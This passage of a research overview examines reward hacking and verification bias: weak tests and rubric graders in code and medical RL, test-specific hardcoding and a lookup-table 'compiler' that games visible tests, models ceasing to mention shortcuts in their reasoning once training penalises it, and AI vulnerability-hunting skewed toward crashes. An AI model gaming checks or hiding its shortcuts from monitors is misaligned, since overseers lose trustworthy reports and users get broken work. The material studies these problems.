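This is good evidence that the weaker check caused the shortcuts, and that the shortcuts grew because training rewarded them. But the evidence comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues say they don't know whether the result extends to other kinds of reasoning.

### When the flaw is a missing test

Zhang's experiment used existing flaws in MBPP, a popular collection of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with about three tests, and a companion project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 more. Zhang trained two groups of models that differed only in whether the original or the extra tests decided the reward. Each group had five runs of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and each run lasted 400 steps on the same 250 exercises. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, committing to the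 analysis before the data existed.

Training on the weaker tests did little measurable harm. On 292 exercises held out from training, all graded with extra tests, the group trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the group trained on the weaker ones. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, well inside the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. However, both groups improved by only about 2 points on the held-out exercises, so a gap at the top of that interval would be about a third of the gain.

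The training scores were much more misleading. The group trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but almost none of that difference appeared on the held-out exercises.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed 47.57% of them as wrong code. Many of the rest failed because the extra tests were defective. One exercise is to find the longest run of capital letters, but because of a bug in the reference solution behind its extra tests, 48 of the 102 tests require wrong answers. Zhang's estimate began at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more failures caused by defective tests. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%. The corresponding figures for two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, were 45% and 63%.

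Zhang thinks training selected errors the models already made and taught them no new exploits. Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. Zhang also examined 11 loopholes that persisted through training. For most of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained model's accepted answers as among the trained model's. In the largest loophole, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, while a model that had learned one trick would probably have repeated it. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

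The share of accepted answers that are wrong might stay flat even if a model writes more faulty code that passes the tests. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are correct, 10% have a fault that the tests miss, and 70% fail. A third of the accepted answers are then wrong. Correct and faulty programs earn the same reward, so suppose training increases both in proportion until no attempts fail. A third of the accepted answers are still wrong, but these wrong answers have grown from 10% to 33% of all attempts. In Zhang's Llama runs, one estimate showed the rewarded faults rising as a share of all attempts, although another was consistent with no change.

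### Why shortcuts grew in one experiment and not the other

Scale is one possible reason, since Helff and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, and Zhang's had at most 1.5 billion. A larger model might find exploits that a smaller one can't. But the smaller GPT-5 models took more shortcuts than the larger ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also found nearly the same growth in wrongly rewarded answers for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Nobody has repeated Zhang's comparison on a larger model, so scale could still matter for missing tests.

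Training length doesn't explain the difference well. The gap in the train puzzles opened at about step 250, while Zhang saw no growth in 400 steps or in an 800-step follow-up with the DeepSeek and Llama models. The follow-up was sensitive enough to be convincing for DeepSeek, but for Llama it had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise. A step also involves different amounts of training in different experiments, and the contrast between OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 suggests that training length sometimes matters.

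I find the kind of loophole a better explanation, but the case for it rests on comparing experiments that differ in other ways too.

In the train puzzles, listing the trains earns a reward of 1 every time. If an honest attempt at a hard puzzle succeeds 10% of the time, it earns 0.1 on average, so training strongly favours listing. In MBPP, a correct program earns the same reward as a faulty one that passes, and a fault that passes in one exercise usually doesn't help in the next. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* supports this explanation, since changing the pattern of errors was enough to change the outcome of training.

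### How often real test suites accept wrong code

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how many tasks have tests that a wrong answer can pass. The audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the SWE-bench software issues. An AI model tried to write code changes that would pass each task's tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran every change that passed alongside the project's own fix and looked for inputs on which the two behaved differently.

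Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. Both models had the same tests, so the rate depends on the model as well as the tests, and tests that are adequate for today's models may be too weak for later ones. An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but on three of those tasks the supposed exploit was actually the correct fix.

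The 57.8% figure is a generous count because a patch can differ from the official fix and still be valid. Counting only inputs described in the issue lowers the rate to 21.8%. The attacker also saw part of the official fix, which a model in training would not see. When the attacker did not see it, the rate on any input was 32.0%.

These figures describe what a test suite would accept from a model trying to cheat. To see what tests had accepted in practice, Rajan checked 873 patches that had passed their tests and were in the training data for the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. AI reviewers judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, and estimates from different reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled these cases. In a newer collection, the rate was 2.3%.

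Some of the wrong fixes targeted the tests directly. One made an exception for the exact file path... 

or, more precisely, the exact location in a data structure, that the test checked. Another recognised the random seeds in the tests and returned answers from a stored table. Zhang found nothing like this in the smaller models, so the absence of deliberate-looking exploits there may not hold for more capable ones.

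### Larger programs with the same number of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that build whole programs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The study does not train the agents. An agent repeatedly rewrites its program and reruns visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests then combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query.

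The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile (among the worst cases), this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Size explains only part of the variation (*R*² = 0.21), and some large programs did well.

Tests also fell from about ten per thousand lines to about one as the programs grew. The short tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, and the long ones average 45,600 lines and 54 tests. The result may therefore reflect sparse testing as much as program size. Large programs and sparse testing often occur together in real projects, because writing more code is now much easier than working out what it should do.

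Zhao and colleagues call the difference a reward hacking gap, but much of it may be ordinary failure. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent might fail the hidden tests even if it had never seen the visible ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, and deliberate exploits were rare. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but richer visible tests raised it by 25 points on a C compiler.

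The compiler task also produced the clearest exploit. One agent wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it wrote a 2,900-line table that matched the test programs to stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because it scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting attempts by their test results was enough to replace a partly working compiler with a useless table, without any change to the model.

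### When the check is a list of criteria

A test suite can't check medical advice, so developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A second model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can then make up for failing a hard one. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for the correct drug dose and 2 points each for five easier items, such as advising the patient to see a doctor. An answer with the correct dose and one easy item earns 7 of 15 points, while an answer with the wrong dose and all five easy items earns 10.

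Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions in this way. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, which is cheap and fairly inaccurate, and others used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models from different companies served as reference judges. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had newly gained credit for and measured the share, by weight, that all three judges rejected.

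With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The stronger grader therefore prevented the growth but still gave some wrong credit. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the reference judges are themselves models that may miss the same errors as the graders.

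The graders wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required claim without stating it, or was on the right topic without making the right point. The proportions of these errors hardly changed during training. This resembles Zhang's finding that models keep making the errors they started with, except that here training made the errors more frequent.

Even with the stronger grader, the answers got worse in ways the rubric barely covered. The reference judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

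About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. Confirming that an answer mentions a drug interaction is much easier than confirming that everything it says about the interaction is correct. The result matches what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when rewarded and unrewarded work compete. It is still a correlation, because nobody retrained the model with more weight on accuracy to see whether the decline would stop.

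Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to study such causes. They give the grader a known bias. They can then see when the model starts to exploit it, and compare biases that are easy to discover with ones that are hard.

### Looking for gaps before training

Before training a model on an automatic check, developers can look for wrong answers that the check accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this by fuzzing the check. A program generates many wrong answers, runs them through both the check and a stricter version of it, and records every answer that only the original check accepts.

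Ray tried this on checks with deliberate bugs. A mathematics check that accepted the first matching number anywhere in an answer passed 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut that to 23%, and comparing numbers more precisely cut it to zero on the same cases. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search using only whether each answer had earned a reward exploited the bugs and found a wrong answer that passed within two tries.

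Zhang's version of this audit needs only sample answers from the untrained model. Zhang sampled 16 answers for each exercise and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This measure predicted where training would later reward suspect code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 exercises would remove about half of those rewards.

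Both methods need a stricter check to compare against. That is realistic for arithmetic and short functions, but checking a medical answer more strictly may take an expert an afternoon. A stricter check can also have drawbacks. When Ray replaced one open-source mathematics checker with a stricter one, the new checker accepted no wrong answers, but it could read only 76% of the answers, down from 90%.

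Repairs also need to be checked. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the exploits, and 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the correct fix. An AI judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan's later pipeline runs every new test on both the correct fix and the wrong one, and it produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

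Careful design can make automatic checks much more accurate where the task allows it. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a check for AI assistants that use phone apps such as email and calendars. It compares each change the assistant makes with the changes a correct solution requires. On 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of the runs it accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone.

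### Training on a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is one of the easiest ways to catch a shortcut, because a model may state that it is going to target the tests. This works only while the model keeps writing such things down, and training that acts on the reasoning itself can make it stop.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its answers that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

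If those features track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the change.

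## What AI bug-hunting records show about crashes and logic errors

If oversight drifts toward outputs that are easy to check, the drift should also appear when AI systems look for faults in real software. Companies now use AI models to search widely used programs for vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker could exploit, and publish what they looked for and found. Some vulnerabilities are memory errors, which an automated crash check can confirm in seconds. Others are logic flaws, where the program runs normally but lets someone do something its owner meant to forbid.

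### What a memory sanitizer can confirm

AddressSanitizer is the usual tool for confirming memory errors. It adds a check before each read or write in a program and places a strip of forbidden memory on either side of every block the program uses. It also marks blocks as forbidden once the program releases them. If the program tries to read or write forbidden memory, the tool stops it and prints a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to the error.

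No correct program reads past the end of a block of memory or uses one it has already released, so false alarms are very rare. Google's *From finding to fixing* puts the false alarm rate close to zero for OSS-Fuzz, a free service that fuzzes open-source projects and reports confirmed security bugs to their maintainers.

Now suppose a fault in the online shop's website lets a visitor open another customer's account page without a password. The server looks up the account and sends the same page the account's owner would get, and every memory access is legal. Sending the page is wrong only because it breaks the shop's rule about who may see it, and the sanitizer has no access to that rule. Repeating the request proves only that the page opens without a password, which the shop might intend for some pages, such as a gift list that customers share with friends.

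### Anthropic's two accounts

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They gave the model the latest code and ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers, with no special instructions for using them. They focused on memory corruption because they could validate it "with relative ease", unlike logic errors that leave the program working. The errors showed up as crashes or in sanitizer reports. The model then removed duplicates and ranked the rest, and human researchers checked each vulnerability.

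Carlini and colleagues had good reason to choose flaws they could easily confirm. AI tools had been sending open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, reports of bugs that did not exist, so the team designed its process to keep false alarms low. That design skewed the results toward easily confirmed flaws, so a count of 500 memory errors doesn't indicate how many logic flaws the same projects contain, or whether the model could have found them.

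Two months later, an overlapping team gave a fuller explanation. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe searches with a stronger model. The bugs they discuss are again mainly memory errors, for four reasons, roughly in order of priority:

1. Critical software such as operating systems and browsers is largely in C and C++, languages that leave memory safety to the programmer.
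2. Experts have audited this code so often that the remaining bugs are hard to find, which makes them a good test of the model.
3. Memory errors are particularly easy to verify.
4. The team has long experience with memory corruption, so it can validate these findings more efficiently.

In the February account, ease of verification is one of four reasons the team looked for memory errors, and it ranks below the importance of the software and the difficulty of the search. It is also part of another reason, the team's experience, which matters partly because it makes validation easier. The account doesn't support the conclusion that the team looked for memory errors only because they were easy to confirm.

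Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs the team sent to Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, proved real, and they cite this as evidence of how easy such bugs are to verify. Claude Opus 4.6 found the bugs by searching nearly 6,000 C++ files, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Mozilla encouraged the team to send its crashing inputs in bulk without validating each one. This was practical because each report came with a test case that Mozilla's engineers could run.

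The perfect score means that all the bugs were real, but it doesn't measure how dangerous they were. The search produced 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity, and Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledge that some reports had no bearing on security. A sanitizer can't determine whether an attacker could exploit an error, so an expert still has to judge that.

Ben Asher and colleagues also say that Claude works best with a "task verifier", a trusted tool that shows the model whether it has achieved its goal. A sanitizer does this for crashes. A model looking for a way around a login page can also run experiments, but it first has to work out who should be allowed in.

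Mythos Preview found many logic flaws, including ways to log in without a password, ways for outsiders to make themselves administrators, and weaknesses in widely used cryptography software. Carlini and colleagues say the model can reliably distinguish what code is supposed to do from what it actually does. They also say they can't validate logic flaws with the near-perfect accuracy they had for memory errors, because the program never takes an obviously forbidden action. They don't report how many logic flaws the model found or what share proved real, so a reader can't compare the model's accuracy on the two kinds of bug.

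The tilt toward crashes also affects how Anthropic measures its models. In one internal test, each model looks for crashes in about 1,000 open-source projects, and researchers grade the worst crash it can cause on a scale of one to five. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for each of two earlier models. Because the test grades only crashes, a model that had improved only at finding login flaws would not have scored higher.

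### What happened after the first reports

Later figures cover a broader mix of findings but don't separate them by kind. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings in open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those that the model rated high or critical, and judged 90.6% to be real. The rate could differ widely between kinds of bug. For example, if half the assessed findings were memory errors and all of those were real, about 81% of the others would be real. The public can't yet properly calculate the rate for each kind, because Anthropic's disclosure ledger gives a bug's class only when its disclosure window closes.

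The findings also mix two kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone has sorted the results. A crash comes with a demonstration, while a hypothesis may be only a plausible reading of the code. A rate for all candidates would therefore depend heavily on what share were crashes.

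Maintainers have been less impressed than the reviewers. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, checked the ledger about five months after Anthropic began sharing Mythos Preview with selected partners. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, which led Garrity to question Anthropic's claim that more than 90% were real. The comparison is harsh because another 2,096 reported findings were still open. However, among findings rated by both the model and maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

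Garrity also cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of five vulnerabilities that the AI search presented as confirmed, curl's maintainers accepted one. Another was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. Curl is unusually well tested, and five cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that a finding that passes one review can still be rejected in a later one.

### Which kinds of flaw the records contain

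Public vulnerability records cover more than one company's searches. The main catalogue is the CVE list, which gives each disclosed vulnerability a number and often describes the type of weakness. In *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, Verma (2026), who works for the security vendor Securin, compared 186 records that credit AI with the discovery against all 40,323 records from 2026 up to that point.

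The article gives two conflicting sets of percentages, one in its summary and one in its main text, and doesn't explain the difference.

| Share of listed weaknesses | AI-credited records | All 2026 records |
|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption, summary | 50.1% | 18.4% |
| Memory corruption, main text | 57.7% | 19.0% |
| Injection, summary | 4.2% | 23.0% |
| Injection, main text | 3.8% | 20.1% |

The comparison is much the same with either set. Memory corruption is about three times as common in the AI-credited records as in the whole list, and injection is about a fifth as common. An injection flaw lets an attacker slip a command into what should be ordinary input, such as a search box. The mismatch is a reason to distrust the exact figures, but fairly large errors would not change the direction of these differences.

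The choice of software to search explains the low share of injection flaws better than ease of verification does. Injection flaws occur mostly in web applications, few of which are written in C or C++. They are often easy to confirm, since a tester can submit a harmless command and see whether the program runs it, so they should be common if AI searches simply found whatever was easiest to verify.

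Verma gives no separate figure for access-control flaws such as the faulty account page. The comparison shows that AI-credited records lean toward memory errors, but not how far logic flaws in particular are under-represented.

A separate count has a very different mix. Palo Alto Networks' *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* describes an automated system, built on several AI models, that searched 3,915 open-source projects in two months and produced 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities. Only 4.0% were memory or calculation errors. The share rises to 8.0% with flaws that exhaust a program's resources or make it unavailable, which fuzzers are also good at finding. The remaining 92% include access control failures, code injection, and flaws that let users reach files they shouldn't be able to access.

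For each finding, the system had to produce a working demonstration and repeat it in a clean environment. This is strong evidence that automatic checking doesn't have to limit a search to crashes. But a demonstration shows what a program does, and someone still has to decide whether the program's owner meant to allow that behavior. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such flaws, and the article doesn't report how many findings maintainers accepted.

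### Targets, ability and credit

Differences in programming language explain much of the disagreement between the two counts. Only 39 of the 3,915 projects in Palo Alto Networks' search were in C or C++, but they produced 14% of the findings. The company says that memory and resource-management problems dominate in those languages, while access-control failures dominate in PHP, Java and Python. A search of mostly C and C++ code would therefore find many more memory errors, even if every kind of flaw took the same effort to confirm.

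Programming language may not explain all of Securin's figure, though. The whole search found 557 memory and calculation errors. Even if all of them were in C or C++, they would make up 29% of the 1,925 findings in those languages, well below Securin's 50 to 58%. The gap is only suggestive, because the two companies classify flaws differently, and one counts its own findings while the other counts published records.

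The choice of which programming language to search also depends partly on how easily bugs can be verified. A team that wants to use crashes to confirm bugs has a reason to search C and C++ code, where that method is most useful. Carlini and colleagues list the importance of the software and the ease of checking as separate reasons, but both favor the same projects, so a team guided by either one alone would produce much the same records.

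Another possibility is that AI models are better at finding memory errors than logic flaws. None of these accounts rules this out, because none measures what share of either kind the models miss. But the logic flaws that Mythos Preview found and the 92% in Palo Alto Networks' count show that models can find many kinds of bugs besides memory errors. Even the February search depended on more than looking for crashes. Claude Opus 4.6 found one memory error in an image library by working out that a compressed file could end up larger than the original. Carlini and colleagues note that tests covering every line of the code could still have missed it.

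Securin's comparison also depends on which organisations credit AI for their discoveries. It uses 186 records, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities from AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. Securin's smaller set could largely reflect the habits of a few organisations that publicise their use of AI. VulnCheck counted 126 published records from Anthropic's program with its partners. If most of those are in Securin's set, the comparison mainly reflects what one company chose to look for.

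*The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) illustrates how much AI use may go unrecorded. Disclosures for Google's Chrome browser rose by 563% in a year, but Garrity found no confirmation of which tools were responsible. Records issued through the code-hosting site GitHub rose by 476%. No reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the GitHub records, and no project for more than about 7%, so a single reporter or project can't explain the rise.

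The most thorough independent review is *SoK*, by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CVE records for January to October rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026, with increases in every class of vulnerability. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, and the share was between 2.4% and 2.8% in each quarter. This count is a minimum, because only 43% of the 2026 records list any finder, and most don't list a tool.

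A rise in every class is hard to reconcile with a surge consisting mainly of AI-found memory errors, though some classes may have risen much more than others. If AI had found all of the roughly 50,000 extra records and half were memory errors, as in the lower of Securin's two figures, memory errors would make up at least 28% of all 2026 records, even if the rest included none. Securin puts their share of all records at 18 to 19%. Its count stops in July, before the busiest months, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests either that AI was responsible for much less than the whole rise, or that unlabeled AI discoveries include fewer memory errors.

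The choice of targets therefore looks like the largest cause of the imbalance in the AI-credited records, and the effort of verification partly influences that choice. None of these sources tracks the classes of AI-found flaws over time, so none can show drift. The two Anthropic accounts shift slightly in the opposite direction, from a search for memory errors in February to one that also reported logic flaws in April.

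### Whether memory errors deserve the attention

AI-credited discoveries concentrate on memory errors, which account for a relatively small share of flaws with a public exploit, meaning published code or instructions for attacking them. Verma found that memory corruption made up only about 10% of weaknesses in 2026 vulnerabilities with a public exploit, while injection made up 24 to 31%, depending on which set of the article's figures one uses. By this measure, greater harm does not seem to justify the focus on memory errors.

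AI-credited flaws looked more dangerous than average in Verma's analysis, where 15.6% had a public exploit, compared with 4.1% of all 2026 records. They were also about four times as likely to appear on Securin's list of vulnerabilities that attackers had used, but that ratio is based on only four cases. In VulnCheck's larger set, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-credited flaws, or 1.3%, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as roughly the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues found that AI-credited records were rated critical or high about as often as other records from the same organisations.

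The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors can also change. Lbath and colleagues cite Google figures showing that memory errors fell from 76% of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as developers adopted languages that prevent most of them. An overseer that still divided its effort in 2025 as it had in 2019 would have been putting far too much of it into memory errors.

### Why reviews score precision

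Lbath and colleagues also rate how well AI systems find vulnerabilities, and their main measure of correctness is precision, the share of reported findings that prove to be real. They say they chose it because anyone can check the findings a system reports, but nobody knows how many vulnerabilities it missed in real software. Measuring misses would require a complete list of the software's faults, or faults that researchers had planted beforehand. Precision also gives maintainers a good idea of how much work they will waste on false alarms.

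A system can raise its precision by reporting only what it can easily confirm. Suppose two AI systems search the earlier program, which has 100 crash faults and 100 logic faults.

| | Crashes only | Crashes and logic faults |
|---|---|---|
| Real crash faults reported | 40 | 40 |
| Real logic faults reported | 0 | 45 |
| False alarms | 0 | 15 |
| Precision | 100% | 85% |
| Share of all faults found | 20% | 42.5% |

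When no rate for human experts is available, Lbath and colleagues call a system "expert" if about nine in ten of its findings hold up. The system that reports only crashes would qualify, while the one that finds more than twice as many faults would get the lower rating of "capable". If a logic fault does three times the harm of a crash, as assumed earlier, the faults found by the "capable" system would do more than four times as much harm in total.

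Lbath and colleagues avoid part of this problem by separately recording the share of known faults a system found, where a source gives it. Most reports on real software can't include this figure, so the headline ratings depend on precision. The 90.6% figure for Mythos Preview is one of the results behind its top rating. It is good evidence that most of the findings Anthropic had assessed were real, but it doesn't cover the flaws the model missed.

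Palo Alto Networks reports a test that shows how many vulnerabilities a model might miss. Several models searched the same 14 projects, and the most productive one found 235 confirmed vulnerabilities, including 185 that no other model found. Missing those 185 did not affect the other models' precision. Even the least productive model found 93 that the rest missed.

### When bounty programs demand proof

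Bug bounty programs pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and AI has flooded some of them with worthless reports. Lbath and colleagues note that maintainers of curl confirmed only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025. Programs have responded by requiring people to prove the flaws they report, which moves much of the verification work from the maintainer to the finder. The effect on logic flaws depends on what programs accept as proof.

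GitHub's *Raising the bar*, from May 2026, requires a working demonstration of real security impact and treats a report without one as incomplete. This doesn't favour crashes in principle, because someone can demonstrate a login flaw by logging in without a password. Deciding whether the behaviour breaks a rule is harder. GitHub says many reports are technically accurate but misunderstand where its responsibility ends. For example, a malicious project may run code on a user's computer, but GitHub regards downloading the project as the user's decision to trust it, so a report can fail even if its demonstration works.

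According to CSO Online (2026), Google's reward program for open-source software now sets a narrower standard for certain tiers, asking for proof such as "OSS-Fuzz reproduction or a merged patch." OSS-Fuzz is built mainly around crashes and sanitizer reports, so someone who finds a memory error can often supply that proof without help. Someone who finds a logic flaw will more often need to persuade a maintainer to merge a patch.

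Chrome's security team filters incoming reports in a similar way. *Shepherding AI Reports*, a staff guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, advises against analyzing an AI-written report in detail unless it includes a plausible stack trace or a simple demonstration that looks workable. Staff may immediately close AI-written reports without either. A report of a logic flaw can pass if it has a good demonstration. But the guide also treats long explanations of hypothetical design weaknesses as a sign of AI writing, and a report of a real design flaw that is hard to demonstrate would look much like that.

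These rules are reasonable for a team with hundreds of reports to read, but they change which faults are worth looking for. In the earlier budget example, a crash fault cost $50 to find and confirm and a logic fault cost $500. A $400 bounty for any proven fault would make only crashes profitable. The program could correct this by paying more than $500 for a logic fault, or by paying someone to investigate promising reports that lack proof.

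A proof requirement could also cause drift if staff close most reports that lack a stack trace and a later manager takes the resulting record of crashes as a reason to tighten the rule. Nobody has shown that this has happened. Lbath and colleagues found two bounty programs that had adopted proof requirements, but found no measurement of how the requirements affected the quality of reports or the flaws people find.

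Easy verification also doesn't guarantee that a bug gets fixed. Lbath and colleagues compare two automated services that mainly report crashes. Developers fixed 71% of OSS-Fuzz's reports within 90 days, but only 26% of those from syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel. OSS-Fuzz is part of the projects' normal workflow, while syzbot sends its reports to outside maintainers in bulk. The services differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that people can still have plenty of work to do when bugs are easy to verify.

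Bounty programs can also counter the tilt toward flaws that are easy to verify. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google has lowered its rewards for Chrome flaws, raised some for Android, and prioritized the kinds of Android flaw that AI tools have more trouble finding. This may draw people toward neglected areas, though a flaw that is hard to find can still be easy to verify. Google still asks for concrete proof that an attacker could exploit a flaw if it is in a part of the Linux kernel that Google doesn't maintain.

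## Studies comparing automatic tests with human and AI review

Most AI-written code is reviewed outside bounty programs. A project runs its tests on the code, and then a person or another model reads it and decides whether to accept it. Researchers can compare the test results with the reviewer's decision. If a reviewer rejects a patch (a proposed change to a program) that passed every test, the tests missed something the reviewer cared about. Every test suite is incomplete, so this alone doesn't show a skew toward outputs that are easy to verify. That would also require overseers to put less effort into checking whatever the tests leave out.

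### What reviewers reject after the tests pass

In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. Without seeing the tests that the original developers had written, the agent passed them in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge (add to the project) without further work.

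Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. One of the four got the core function wrong, a mistake that tests are meant to catch. The other three worked, but METR found that all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that repairing the four would take 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. That is real work, but it has little to do with logic-level failures, and four patches are too few to give a rate.

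METR (2026) ran a much larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

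Even so, the models scored about 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch after the first review.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder, reporting on the study, stressed that many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The mix of reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more functional errors in its patches that had passed the tests. With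 Claude Opus 4, the main change was that patches that would have failed the tests now had only quality problems, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

The rejections for wrong behaviour matter most here, but they are also the least certain. The maintainers judged the patches by reading them because they couldn't run the projects' usual checks on such old code, so some of the bugs they reported may not exist. They also knew that every patch had passed an automatic grader, which could have made them less careful about behaviour and more attentive to style. METR had no comparison group of maintainers who didn't know this, so the study can't show whether a passing test changes what a reviewer looks for.

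The tests made fewer mistakes of the opposite kind, rejecting valid fixes. METR had maintainers review some patches that failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI notes that tests from real projects can be too strict for a benchmark because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

If AI developers train models on tests and neglect everything else, the gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments should widen with each new model. METR found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. But the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available when they came out. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores. This is weak evidence of drift, and the newest model in the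 study is over a year old.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its tasks or their solutions in training. A model that remembers the official fix could both pass the tests and satisfy the maintainers, so contamination might hide part of the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments.

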